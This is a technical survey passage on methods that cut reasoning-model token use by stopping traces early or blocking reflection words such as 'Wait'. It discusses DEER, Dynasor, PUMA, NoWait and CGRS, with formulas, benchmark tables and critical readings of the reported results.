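With $\alpha = 0.2$, the variance reflects roughly the last five paragraphs. After the first 20 paragraphs, the software ends the trace as soon as $\hat V$ falls below a threshold. Since the rule checks whether the uncertainty is stable, it would also stop a trace whose uncertainty had settled at a high level.

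On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, EAT used 13–21% fewer tokens than a fixed token limit with the same accuracy. This comparison is harder than the usual one with full traces, because a fixed limit already saves tokens. Each check takes about as long as generating one extra token, while generating a full trial answer took more than 50 times as long. A small model can also compute the entropy by reading a larger model's trace. Wang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide when to stop a 70-billion-parameter one. The method can therefore work with commercial models that provide their reasoning but not their probabilities.

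EAT does poorly on questions the model cannot solve, because on many of them the entropy never settles and the model reasons up to the limit of 10,000 tokens. For GPQA Diamond, Wang and colleagues present results only for questions that the model eventually answered correctly more than 80% of the time. A user without the answer key could not select questions this way and would save fewer tokens.

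ThinkBrake is simpler still, because it inserts nothing. At the end of each sentence, it compares the probability of the end-of-thinking token, $p(e)$, with that of the most likely other token, $p(y^*)$, and ends the trace if

$$\log\frac{p(y^*)}{p(e)} \le \tau$$

For Qwen3 models, Song and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.1, so the trace ends when the end-of-thinking token is at least 90% as likely as the most likely other token. For Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, they set $\tau$ to 2.5, which lowers the threshold to 8%. They chose both values using a separate set of mathematics problems, and the difference suggests that $\tau$ needs to be calibrated for each new model.

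Stopping based on the ratio of the two probabilities works much better than stopping based on their difference. When many continuations are plausible, even the most likely token may have a probability of only 5%. An end-of-thinking token at 0.1% is then just 4.9 percentage points behind, although it is 50 times less likely, so the difference rule may stop the model in the middle of its reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the difference rule reduced Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy from 64.1% to 47.0%, while the ratio rule reduced it to 62.6%.

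On average over six math and science test sets, ThinkBrake kept the accuracy of three ordinary Qwen3 models within 0.3 points of the baseline while using 8–19% fewer thinking tokens. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it cut thinking tokens by 26.5% but lowered accuracy by 4 points, mostly because of AIME, where accuracy fell by 9.9 points on the 2024 problems and 13.4 on the 2025 problems. Apparently, a model can come close to ending its trace while it still needs more reasoning to solve a hard problem.

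Two more methods rely on uncertainty in the trace itself. *EntroCut* (2026) uses entropy to decide where to truncate the reasoning of small models, and reports minimal loss of accuracy. *Confidence-Coverage Gating for Early Exit* stops the reasoning when the model begins a new line with a connecting word it predicts with low confidence, provided the previous step is similar enough in meaning to the question.

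### Stricter tests of a trial answer

Several methods keep DEER's trial answers but require more than a high average confidence. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025) replace the average with the minimum. The model writes a trial answer every 1,000 tokens, and the trace ends only if every token in that answer reaches the threshold. In the three-token example above, the score would be 0.855. They argue that the minimum suits short numerical answers, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong and an average can hide a low-confidence digit.

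Nogueira and colleagues tested the rule on AIME 2025 with 64 runs per model, far more than most studies use. At a threshold of 0.99, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved an average of 13.98 of the 30 problems, compared with 14.31 without the rule, and saved about 1,060 thinking tokens per question. Lowering the threshold to 0.96 raised the saving to 1,760 tokens and the loss to 0.92 of a problem. The loss at 0.99 is small but probably real, since 25 of the 64 runs did worse with the rule and only 8 did better, although Nogueira and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved. With Phi-4-reasoning-plus, all four thresholds from 0.96 to 0.99 gave the same result, because the model's certainty was nearly always close to 0 or 1.

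A score can also depend on how the software asks for the answer, especially in small models. Yang and colleagues address this in a variant called DEER-Pro, which draws trial answers with several different prompts in parallel. It averages their confidence scores and subtracts the average distance of the scores from that mean:

$$C_{\text{cal}} = C_{\text{avg}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert C_i - C_{\text{avg}}\rvert$$

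If four prompts give confidence scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90, their mean is 0.96, which would pass a threshold of 0.95. Their average distance from the mean is 0.03, and subtracting it gives a corrected score of 0.93, so the model continues. On the distilled 7B model, this correction raised average accuracy from 69.2% to 69.7% but reduced the saving from 38.5% to 34.2%. The 34.2% doesn't account for the additional trial answers.

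*SABER* (2026) perturbs the reasoning adversarially, then checks whether the trial answer's meaning and the model's confidence in it stay the same. On the distilled 7B model, average accuracy rose from 67.8% to 69.0% with 30.2% fewer reasoning tokens. The largest saving across the models tested was 39.8%.

Other methods track how confidence changes during reasoning. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) observed that correct traces often reach a confident answer early, while incorrect ones tend to be long and unproductive. Their method, CoDE-Stop, decides when to stop based on how confidence changes from one trial answer to the next. They report using 25–50% fewer total tokens than full reasoning, with a better balance of accuracy and compute than earlier stopping methods. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning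 Aggregation* (2026) similarly combines two signals over several recent steps, on the grounds that a single confidence reading is often unreliable.

### Why confidence can mislead

The model's confidence depends on the trace it has written, including any mistakes. If the trace has concluded that x = 6, the model is likely to answer 6 whether or not that is right. Nogueira and colleagues found that average certainty kept rising towards 1 as traces grew longer, even after the number of correct answers had levelled off. They suggest that late reasoning mostly reinforces a conclusion the trace already contains.

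From their results, we can also estimate how often highly certain answers are wrong. In one test, the system answered only if its certainty reached 0.99, gaining a point for each correct answer and losing one for each wrong one. The distilled 14B model averaged 13.98 correct answers and a total score of −0.78, which implies about 14.8 wrong answers per run. So roughly half of the answers that met the 0.99 threshold were wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus did much better, with 21.4 correct answers and about 4.1 wrong ones.

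The timing of certainty made a large difference for the 14B model. Its score peaked at 6.91, after 11,000 tokens. Among the answers it became certain of between then and 31,000 tokens, wrong ones outnumbered correct ones by nearly eight. This fits the pattern behind CoDE-Stop, which is that answers a model becomes certain of early are more likely to be right than those it becomes certain of late.

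But stopping on all these wrong answers lowered the 14B model's score by an average of only a third of a problem per run. Stopping early loses a correct answer only if further reasoning would have fixed the mistake, and on most of these questions it would not have. A stopping rule therefore works as long as confidence predicts whether the answer will change, but the same score may badly mislead a user who takes it as a sign that the answer is correct.

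Overconfidence causes premature stops in some models. On MATH-500, Xiang and colleagues tested separately the two conditions that DEER applies to Qwen3. Stopping based on the confidence score alone gave the lowest accuracy. Accuracy was higher when they ignored the score and stopped whenever the model wrote the end-of-thinking token after its trial answer. They argue that models learn during training to end their reasoning when an answer seems right, so this behavior carries information that the token probabilities lack.

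Yang and colleagues noticed a different problem with long answers, in which easy tokens dilute the few that matter. Much of a program is boilerplate, such as the closing line that returns a result, and a model predicts it with near certainty whether or not the solution is good. Suppose that in a program of 100 tokens, 95 have a probability of 0.999 and the other five, where the model chooses between algorithms, have a probability of 0.4. The arithmetic mean is 0.969 and the geometric mean 0.954, so both pass a threshold of 0.95, but the chance of the model making all five choices the same way again is about 1%. This does not show that the solution is wrong, since several different programs may be correct, but it does show that the score is a poor measure of whether the solution is right.

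A method that examines only the first token of the answer may work no better on code, since programs often begin with the same import or function definition regardless of what comes next. Even in mathematics, Wang and colleagues found that EAT was informative on older distilled models only when the words "The final answer:" came before the measured token.

DEER nevertheless did well on programming in its developers' tests. With the threshold raised to 0.97, it shortened the distilled 14B model's output by 62.7% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, and raised the pass rate by 4.3 points from 89.0%. On BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks call on many software libraries, it shortened output by 67.1% and lowered the pass rate by 0.2 points. Programming traces may contain so much repetition that most can be stopped safely even with a poor signal. But raising the threshold improved the pass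 rate and lengthened the traces, so the score is somewhat informative about programs.

Xiang and colleagues avoid trial answers for this reason. When the model generates a reflection word, their method, DTSR, gives it the question and the reasoning so far in a separate prompt and asks it to rate from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient. The reasoning stops only if the score is 100. The method also works for essays and other open-ended tasks, which have no short answer to extract. On the three Qwen3 models, it shortened the output by 28.9–34.9%, and average accuracy changed by −0.9 to +0.4 points. On LiveCodeBench, it removed more than half the output with little loss.

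When Xiang and colleagues asked for the score in the middle of the trace instead of in a separate prompt, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95.0% to 94.2%, and the average output grew from 2,247 tokens to 3,254. They conclude that a model is better at judging reasoning that it reads as someone else's work.

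## Stopping when repeated trial answers agree

Another way to judge a trial answer is to compare it with earlier ones. If a trace gives the same answer at several checkpoints in a row, more reasoning may be unlikely to change it. This test uses only the text of the answers, so it works even when the model's token probabilities are unavailable.

### Dynasor and Answer Convergence

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex*, built this test into Dynasor, a system for serving reasoning models to many users. Certaindex is their name for the measure of agreement. At regular intervals, typically every 64 tokens, Dynasor adds the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" to the trace, followed by a prompt for the final answer, and records the reply. At the $k$-th trial answer, it computes the share of the last $w$ answers that match the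 newest one:

$$C_k = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=k-w+1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_j = y_k]$$

Here $y_j$ is the $j$-th trial answer, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Dynasor ends the trace once $C_k$ reaches a threshold, and ignores replies that contain words such as "wait" or "hmm". The released settings require between two and eight identical answers in a row. *TERMINATOR* (2026), a paper on learning where to exit, used the mildest setting as a baseline. That baseline required eight identical answers at 64-token intervals, so it could not exit before about 512 tokens.

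In support of the rule, Fu and colleagues report that on AMC 2023, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a median of 2,700 tokens per problem but could typically give the correct answer after 830. They also prove that an answer that stays the same for long enough approaches the one the full trace would give. The proof assumes that the model's predictions eventually settle into a fixed distribution and that the window is long enough to detect this. It therefore doesn't cover cases where a model repeats one answer for longer than the window and then changes it.

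On three distilled Qwen models and three mathematics test sets, Fu and colleagues report 11–29% fewer tokens at the same accuracy.

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, insert the end-of-thinking token after every sentence, take the model's most likely answer, and stop after ten identical answers in a row. To motivate this method, they measured the point in each full trace after which the answer never changes again. For the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this point most often came about 80% of the way through on GSM8K and MATH-500, and about 90% on GPQA and AIME. A rule acting during generation can't identify this point, because the answer could still change later.

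The table gives accuracy with full reasoning, accuracy with the ten-answer rule, and the change in tokens. NaturalQuestions consists of factual questions that people typed into Google. The MATH-500 results cover 100 of its problems.

| Test set | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 11.6 → 12.4 (−29%) | 35.0 → 38.4 (−37%) | 41.6 → 43.0 (−45%) |
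| GSM8K | 81.0 → 81.0 (−6%) | 89.4 → 87.6 (−18%) | 96.8 → 89.0 (−55%) |
| MATH-500 | 91.0 → 67.0 (−67%) | 91.0 → 55.0 (−75%) | 98.0 → 59.0 (−77%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 22.2 → 11.1 (−66%) | 33.3 → 14.1 (−76%) | 25.3 → 15.2 (−81%) |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 → 13.3 (−87%) | 73.3 → 13.3 (−82%) | 76.7 → 20.0 (−81%) |

This rule achieves the "little or no accuracy drop" claimed in the abstract only on the factual questions and some of the grade-school mathematics. When Min and colleagues ran it on five models and harder test sets, average accuracy fell by 23 to 59 points.

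Liu and Wang also trained a classifier to predict, from the model's activations, whether the current answer would last until the end of the trace. With the 32-billion-parameter model, this method scored 90% on MATH-500 and saved 17% of the tokens. It evidently works much better than counting how long an answer has lasted so far.

### Agreement within one trace and across several

An older technique, self-consistency, also relies on agreement. It samples several traces independently for the same question and takes the most common answer. If each trace has a 30% chance of ending in a particular wrong answer, five independent traces will all give that answer only 0.24% of the time. Five trial answers from one trace are much weaker evidence, because each builds on the same reasoning as the one before, plus a few dozen new tokens. If that reasoning contains a mistake, all five may well repeat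 it.

Fu and colleagues use Certaindex for both kinds of agreement. For $n$ independent traces, of which $n_i$ give answer $i$, they compute

$$\tilde H = \frac{\log n - H}{\log n}, \qquad H = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\log\frac{n_i}{n}$$

This measure of agreement equals 1 if all the traces agree and 0 if they all differ. If eight of ten traces give one answer and two give another, it is 0.78. The "up to 50%" saving in the Dynasor paper's abstract comes from methods that sample several traces, where Dynasor can stop sampling once enough of them agree. The rest of this section presents evidence against using agreement to decide when to stop, but that evidence concerns only single traces.

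### A search through 3,520 rules

In September 2026, Mo and colleagues tested whether any version of the single-trace rule is both accurate and economical. They stored full traces from three runs each of the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 (18 combinations of model, test set and run). They then applied 3,520 versions of the rule to the stored traces. The versions differed in how many recent trial answers were compared (1 to 30), what share had to agree (60%, 80% or 100%), how often the model had to give a trial answer, how long the trace had to be before the first exit, and whether hesitant or malformed answers counted.

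Mo and colleagues assigned 60% of the problems to a training set, 20% to a selection set and 20% to a test set, so no problem appeared in more than one. They also fixed three acceptance gates in advance, each with a maximum loss of accuracy and a minimum net saving. To pass, a rule also had to save tokens in at least 80% of the 18 combinations, or 70% for the loosest gate. They recorded this protocol in their own repository with a hash that reveals later changes, but did not register it externally, so readers have to trust them about when they fixed it.

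As a control, they ran DEER, which stops based on the model's confidence, through the same procedure with 14 thresholds. The table shows the results on the selection set.

| Gate | Maximum loss | Minimum net saving | Smallest loss of any agreement rule with that saving | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 points | 10% | 2.7 points | 0.33 points, saving 28.2% |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 6.2 points | 1.03 points, saving 29.6% |
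| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 11.8 points | 2.75 points, saving 31.9% |

None of the 3,520 agreement rules passed any gate. Only 40 lost at most one point, and the best of those saved 0.2% of the tokens. None would have passed even if the tokens used for trial answers were not counted. On the training and selection sets together, the agreement rule that lost the least accuracy at a 28% net saving lost 6.0 points, while DEER lost 0.5.

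The paper is inconsistent about DEER. According to its abstract, DEER passes all three gates, but according to a sentence in an appendix, neither agreement nor DEER passes the conservative gate. The tables support the abstract. In one, DEER loses 0.33 points and saves 28.2%, which is well within the conservative gate, and another lists DEER as passing all three. The appendix sentence is probably left over from an earlier draft.

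DEER passed only with strict thresholds, from 0.97 to 0.995. At 0.95, the value Yang and colleagues typically use, it lost 5.9 points, more than any gate allows. The settings chosen on the selection set also passed the conservative gate on the test set and on two models that Mo and colleagues had held out, a distilled Llama model and a larger distilled Qwen model.

The gap between agreement and DEER is more robust than the finding that no agreement rule passes. All 18 combinations count equally towards the average, although the selection set has only six AIME problems and eight AMC problems. One AIME problem in one run therefore moves the average by 0.9 points, nearly the whole loss that the conservative gate allows. When Mo and colleagues weighted all problems equally, 634 rules lost at most one point, and the best of these saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%. The result also depends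 on the choice of problems, so a study with only one set could easily have reported a working rule. On the training set, 478 rules passed the conservative gate, and 364 of those also passed on the test set, but no rule passed on the selection set.

DEER also checks at different places in the trace, which might have explained its advantage. Mo and colleagues tested this by swapping the signals and the checkpoints, and found that DEER's checkpoints helped but its confidence signal made the larger difference. They compared the largest net saving available for a loss of at most one point. The agreement test saved 0.2% at its original checkpoints and 3.9% at DEER's, while confidence saved 13.9% at the original checkpoints and 28.3% at DEER's.

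They also replayed Dynasor's released rule with its own prompt. At the default setting, which requires three identical answers, accuracy fell by 56 points with the distilled model and 70 with Qwen3-8B. Even at the mildest setting, it fell by 31.6 points on the selection set and 16.6 on the test set. These losses are hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' reported savings at equal accuracy. In Min and colleagues' tests of five models, Dynasor's average accuracy loss ranged from 0.1 to 12.1 points, and it saved no tokens on two of the models. Differences in settings probably explain part of the spread, since the number of identical answers required has a large effect.

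### Why a wrong answer can repeat

On problem 68 of MATH-500, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model gives the wrong answer 37 at ten checkpoints in a row. A rule that requires three identical answers stops it at token 256, but in the full trace the model later reaches the correct answer, 46.

A longer window doesn't always help. On problem 320, which asks for a cosine, the same model answers 0 at the first 27 checkpoints, up to token 1,728, before reaching the correct answer, −24/25. Problem 253 asks what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. The model answers "D" at every checkpoint from token 384 to token 1,600, although the question isn't multiple-choice.

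In cases like these, the model probably has no answer yet and produces one only because it is prompted to. Mo and colleagues tested this explanation by requesting an answer from the same unfinished traces in two different wordings. The two wordings led to different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace, compared with 16% in the final third. If the model had already settled on a wrong answer, it should usually have given that answer to both wordings. Over 46,360 comparisons, the two wordings produced correct answers at nearly the same rate, so the disagreement did not come from one bad prompt.

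Two annotators also examined 134 cases in which the trial answers agreed on a wrong answer. In 57% of them the model had not yet reached a conclusion, in 19% the answer was an artifact of the format, like the "D" above, and in 25% the model had reached a wrong conclusion. These cases all come from one model on MATH-500 and a rule with a short window, which tends to catch reasoning before it is finished, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

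Requiring more identical answers reduces premature stops but removes most of the saving in tokens. The next table shows results for one rule, which prompts the model for an answer every 128 tokens, as the required number of identical answers increases.

| Identical answers required | Net saving | Stops on an answer the trace later abandons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.8% | 60.3% |
| 3 | 75.9% | 33.7% |
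| 8 | 43.6% | 13.7% |
| 12 | 32.0% | 10.6% |
| 24 | 12.9% | 7.0% |
| 30 | 8.2% | 7.2% |

When the rule required 12 identical answers, 216 of its stops gave a different answer from the one at the end of the full trace. Stopping prevented a correction in 155 of these cases and avoided a change from a correct answer to a wrong one in 16. In the other 45, both answers were wrong.

Some imbalance between the 155 spoiled answers and the 16 preserved ones is inevitable, because about 93% of the traces ended correctly and stopping early had far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to prevent. The counts also leave out traces that reached the token limit. Counting those as wrong raises the number of preserved answers from 16 to 57, still far below 155.

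Min and colleagues independently found the same weakness in traces from five models on five test sets. When three consecutive steps first gave the same answer, that answer was wrong in 64% of cases on average, and the full trace would have corrected 55% of those errors. The first answer with a confidence above 0.95 was wrong in 44% of cases, and the full trace would have corrected 42% of those errors. Stopping at that confidence threshold therefore gave fewer wrong answers than stopping on agreement, but it also ended many traces too early.

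### Agreement as one check among several

Agreement may still be useful alongside another signal. PUMA, the method that Min and colleagues propose, pays no attention to trial answers until the reasoning itself has begun to repeat:

1. After each step of the trace, a small model converts the step into a vector and compares it with the vector of the previous step. If their cosine similarity exceeds 0.35, PUMA marks the step as redundant.
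2. At a redundant step, PUMA draws a trial answer and computes its confidence from the token probabilities, much as DEER does.
3. At the next redundant step, it draws another. It ends the trace if the first answer's confidence was above 0.98, the two answers match, and confidence has not dropped by more than 0.03.

As a fallback, after 50 steps PUMA can stop a trace that keeps repeating itself without passing these tests, if at least one trial answer so far had a confidence above 0.8.

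Across the five models and five test sets, PUMA generated 26.2% fewer tokens than full reasoning, counting its trial answers. Average accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points, depending on the model. However, Min and colleagues weighted the token savings by the number of questions but gave each test set equal weight when averaging accuracy, so 30 AIME problems count as much as 675 olympiad problems. If accuracy is also weighted by the number of questions, the largest gain, 2.2 points on the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, becomes a loss of about 0.8 points, and four of the five models lose between 0.3 and 0.8 points. These losses are small compared with the token savings, but the results give little reason to think that PUMA improves accuracy.

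Removing the agreement test lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.3%. Removing the redundancy check instead lowered it to 56.1%, and removing the confidence test lowered it to 53.7%. Without the redundancy check, the number of trial answers also more than tripled.

PUMA requires training. Min and colleagues fine-tuned its 600-million-parameter redundancy detector on about 700,000 examples, and paid about $2,000 to have other language models label and write them. They used the same detector for all five reasoning models but had to set the fallback separately for each. PUMA generated 10 to 14 trial answers per question on the two models for which they give counts. In timed runs on three models, it was 1.15 to 1.40 times as fast as full reasoning.

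Programs need a looser definition of agreement, since two correct solutions rarely match word for word. PUMA compares roughly the first 50 tokens of each trial program and treats 80% similarity as agreement. On LiveCodeBench, it saved 18–19% of the tokens and lost at most 1.5 points. Min and colleagues also ran Dynasor on the same problems. With the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, it used three times as many tokens as full reasoning and lost 8.8 points.

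Shortcut decoding, presented in *Think Faster Than Words* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, ACL 2026), also waits for stability but does not use trial answers. It takes two readings after each paragraph of the trace. One is the model's average uncertainty about the tokens it has just written. The other is a small classifier's estimate, based on the model's activations, of whether the reasoning so far is enough for a correct answer. The method stops the reasoning at once if either reading is extremely favorable. If the readings are only moderately favorable, it stops once they have stayed so for several paragraphs in a row.

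On three models and four mathematics test sets, shortcut decoding shortened the traces by 12–47%, or about 35% on average, and accuracy did not fall in any of the 12 comparisons. With the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, it gained 10 correct answers and lost 8 on MATH-500, and gained 4 and lost 1 on AIME 2024. Liu and colleagues conclude that the improvement is not random fluctuation, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

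Their tests also don't measure how much the stability requirement helps, because each test removed one of the two readings but kept the requirement. The classifier alone matched the full method's 91.2% on MATH-500 and cut tokens by 37% instead of 40%.

Shortcut decoding needs a classifier trained for each kind of task. It also needs access to the model's activations, so it cannot be used with commercial models that keep them private. The reported token counts exclude the final answer.

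## Blocking the words that start a re-check

The software can prevent the model from writing the reflection words that DEER uses as checkpoints, such as "Wait", rather than cutting the trace short. The model then has to continue in some other way, perhaps by stating its answer.

### Logit masking

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, introduced NoWait in June 2025. It works in three steps:

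1. To choose the keywords, they ran QwQ-32B on AIME 2025 32 times and picked out the most frequent words that mark a new chunk of reasoning. They give the number of keywords as 15 but print 17. Besides "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", the list includes verbs of checking such as "verify" and common words such as "but", "now", "other" and "any".
2. A model's vocabulary may contain separate tokens for "wait", "Wait" and "WAIT". For each model, the software therefore collects every token that contains a keyword, and the researchers remove false matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh".
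3. At every step of generation, the software replaces the logits of these tokens with a large negative number.

The third step is called logit masking. The softmax function turns a large negative logit into a probability of practically zero, and the other tokens share what is left in proportion to their original probabilities. If $K$ is the set of blocked tokens, the new probability of any other token $i$ is

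$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{1 - \sum_{k \in K} p_k}$$

Suppose the model has just finished a calculation and gives "Wait" a probability of 60%, "So" 30% and "Therefore" 10%. Blocking "Wait" raises "So" to 75% and "Therefore" to 25%.

The mask blocks a word even where it has nothing to do with a re-check. "But" often introduces an ordinary contrast, and "any" and "other" are rarely signs of doubt. The search for variants also depends heavily on the manual filtering, since "know" contains "now" and "many" contains "any". In one trace about a video of a pendulum, the model QvQ-72B-Preview wrote "any" and "another" in Chinese and "other" in Spanish in the middle of English sentences, which bypassed the mask.

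### NoWait's results

Wang and colleagues planned five runs per test set, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and counted a trace that reached the limit as wrong. The table gives accuracy without and with NoWait, and the change in tokens.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.25 → 95.50 (−30%) | 73.33 → 71.33 (−16%) | 66.67 → 68.00 (−31%) |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.00 → 96.00 (−28%) | 70.00 → 69.33 (−26%) | 59.33 → 62.67 (−23%) |
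| Qwen3-32B | 97.50 → 96.67 (−13%) | 81.33 → 83.33 (−16%) | 66.67 → 64.44 (−14%) |

Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four, mostly by small amounts. QwQ-32B's gain on AIME 2025, for example, was two more correct answers in 150 attempts. The savings are more consistent, although the abstract's "27%–51%" overstates them for Qwen3-32B, which never saved more than 16% on these tests. On GPQA Diamond, the same model lost 6 points of accuracy while saving 15%, so the mathematics results may not carry over to science.

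NoWait also compared well with fine-tuning for brevity. On AIME 2024, it cut the output of QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of QwQ, by 36% and left accuracy unchanged at 42%. Fine-tuning the model with a method called O1-Pruner cut output by 52%, but accuracy fell to 33%.

Results were worse on questions about images, where accuracy fell in all eight comparisons. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a small model, lost about 2 points on each of three test sets while writing 40–51% fewer tokens. On the fourth, EMMA-mini, which requires reasoning over text and pictures together, it wrote 60% fewer tokens and lost 7.25 points, about a fifth of its correct answers. The larger QvQ-72B-Preview lost between 0.1 and 4 points while writing 21–30% fewer tokens.

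Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes models re-check too readily, and that NoWait reduces this tendency without removing reflection altogether. In one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B normally derives essentially the same algebra five times. Under NoWait, it still discards an invalid root and checks its solution against both equations, but only once. The pendulum example is less reassuring. The normal trace covers several ways adding an object might change the pendulum's energy. The NoWait trace describes the video and then gives the same answer without comparing the options, using 445 tokens instead of 2,119.

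### Blocking "Wait" only when it is improbable

NoWait treats every re-check alike. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove only those that confirm what the trace has already established. They collected the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions to 500 mathematics problems, one per problem. A larger language model then labelled whether each step was a reflection and, if so, whether it affirmed the earlier reasoning. These labels agreed with manual ones 80.6% of the time on a test set of 20 problems.

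The confirming reflections tended to begin with a less probable word than the others. When the researchers restarted the model at these points with different first words, it often went on solving the problem. At other reflections, all the likely first words led to a re-check. A low probability for "Wait" therefore suggests that the model could just as well move on. Their method sets the probability of "Wait" and "wait" to zero whenever it is below a threshold.

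The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC 2023, GSM8K and MATH-500, with the change in tokens in brackets.

| Model | No blocking | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64.9 | 65.2 (−6.5%) | 64.2 (−18.7%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 81.3 | 82.8 (−4.7%) | 80.2 (−17.2%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 88.2 | 89.0 (−0.6%) | 87.2 (−1.0 points, −12.2%) |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2 | 92.2 (−2.6%) | 91.2 (−9.6%) |
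| Qwen3-32B | 92.5 | 92.3 (−2.7%) | 91.9 (−8.4%) |

Liu and colleagues found that blocking below a threshold of 0.3 mostly removes confirming reflections, which fits the method's rationale but saves little. The savings of 8.4% to 18.7% that they emphasize come from thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9, which they chose separately for each model after seeing the results. Those thresholds also block many other reflections, and at 0.9 every model lost between 0.6 and 1.1 points.

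On the smallest model, blocking "but" and "alternatively" as well as "wait" at the 0.9 threshold increased the saving from 18.7% to 44%, but average accuracy fell to 62.4%. "But" matters partly because it often comes just before "wait".

A stricter block can also lengthen the trace. On GPQA Diamond, the 0.9 threshold made the output of all three distilled models 2.5–5% longer than with no blocking. The researchers do not explain why, but a model without its usual way of changing course may spend longer on an unproductive approach.

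### Blocking more as certainty rises

Certainty-guided reflection suppression, or CGRS, decides how often to block reflection words by drawing trial answers. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, introduced it in August 2025. At every paragraph break, the model writes a trial answer of $n$ tokens, and the software computes a certainty score from the average entropy of the token distributions:

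$$C = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i}{\log |V|}$$

Here $H_i$ is the entropy at the $i$-th token, the same measure of uncertainty that EAT uses, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Dividing by $\log |V|$, the highest possible entropy, keeps $C$ between 0 and 1. The score then sets the probability of blocking:

$$p = \max\left(0,\; \frac{C - \delta}{1 - \delta}\right)$$

The experiments use $\delta = 0.9$, so the model can write any reflection word when the score is 0.9 or less. At a score of 0.95, the software blocks "Wait", "But", "Alternatively", "Hmm" and their variants with probability 0.5, choosing again before each token. At a score of 1, it always blocks them.

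The threshold is more lenient than it looks, because $\log |V|$ is large. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size that Qwen models use, $\log |V|$ is 11.9. If a model assigns probability 0.5 to each of two one-token answers, the entropy is 0.69, which gives $C = 0.94$ and $p = 0.42$. CGRS would therefore block re-checks 42% of the time even when both answers are equally likely.

Huang and colleagues compared this rule with fixed blocking probabilities on AMC 2023, using the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

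| Probability of blocking | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal generation) | 87.5% | 5,861 |
| 0.25 | 81.7% | 3,729 |
| 0.5 | 80.0% | 3,266 |
| 1 | 76.7% | 2,373 |
| Guided by certainty | 88.3% | 3,406 |

Stronger fixed blocking made the output shorter and less accurate. The certainty-guided version (CGRS) cut the length by 41.9% without losing accuracy. At a similar length, fixed blocking at 0.5 gave about ten fewer correct answers over three runs of 40 problems, so the timing of the block appears to matter. But the same model lost accuracy under CGRS on other test sets, by 3.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.4 on GPQA Diamond.

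On average across four test sets, CGRS shortened the output of six models by 18.5–41.9% and changed their accuracy by −2.0 to +3.0 points. If the measured output lengths exclude the trial answers, which the software generates separately from the main trace, the net reduction is smaller.

Unlike early exit, CGRS does not rely on the end-of-thinking token. This is an advantage with QwQ-32B, which often continues to re-check its work after that token, so closing its trace early may save few tokens. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the early-exit method DEER shortened this model's output by 13.3%, while CGRS shortened it by 30.5%. Average accuracy stayed within about half a point of the baseline with both methods.

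### How one "wait" leads to another

Blocking a "wait" can save more text than the re-check it would have started, because one "wait" makes others more likely. Ding, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (June 2025) by inserting a "wait" into each of 100 responses that contained none, using the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. Over the next 20 positions, another "wait" became about 100 times more likely.

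Even after a hundredfold increase, the probability of "wait" at each position can be small, but the chance of it appearing grows with each token. At 0.01% per token, the model has a 0.2% chance of writing "wait" somewhere in the next 20 tokens, and raising the probability to 1% per token increases that chance to 18%. Each new "wait" may then start the process again.

The CGRS ablation fits this account. Blocking the words a quarter of the time shortened the output by 36%, while blocking them all the time shortened it by 60%. A quarter of the blocking therefore gave more than half of the reduction, as expected if blocking one word also prevented some later ones. This is only indirect evidence, since a single re-check can be long.

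Ding and colleagues also report that "wait" had an average probability of 0.88 where it appeared, whereas Liu and colleagues found low probabilities for confirming reflections. This may be because the samples differed. Ding and colleagues used the 100 responses with the most "wait" tokens, which probably include traces stuck in a loop. Liu and colleagues excluded repeated reflections at the end of a trace, after noticing that the probability of the first word rose with each repetition. A rule that blocks only improbable words can therefore help to prevent a loop, but may do nothing once one has started.

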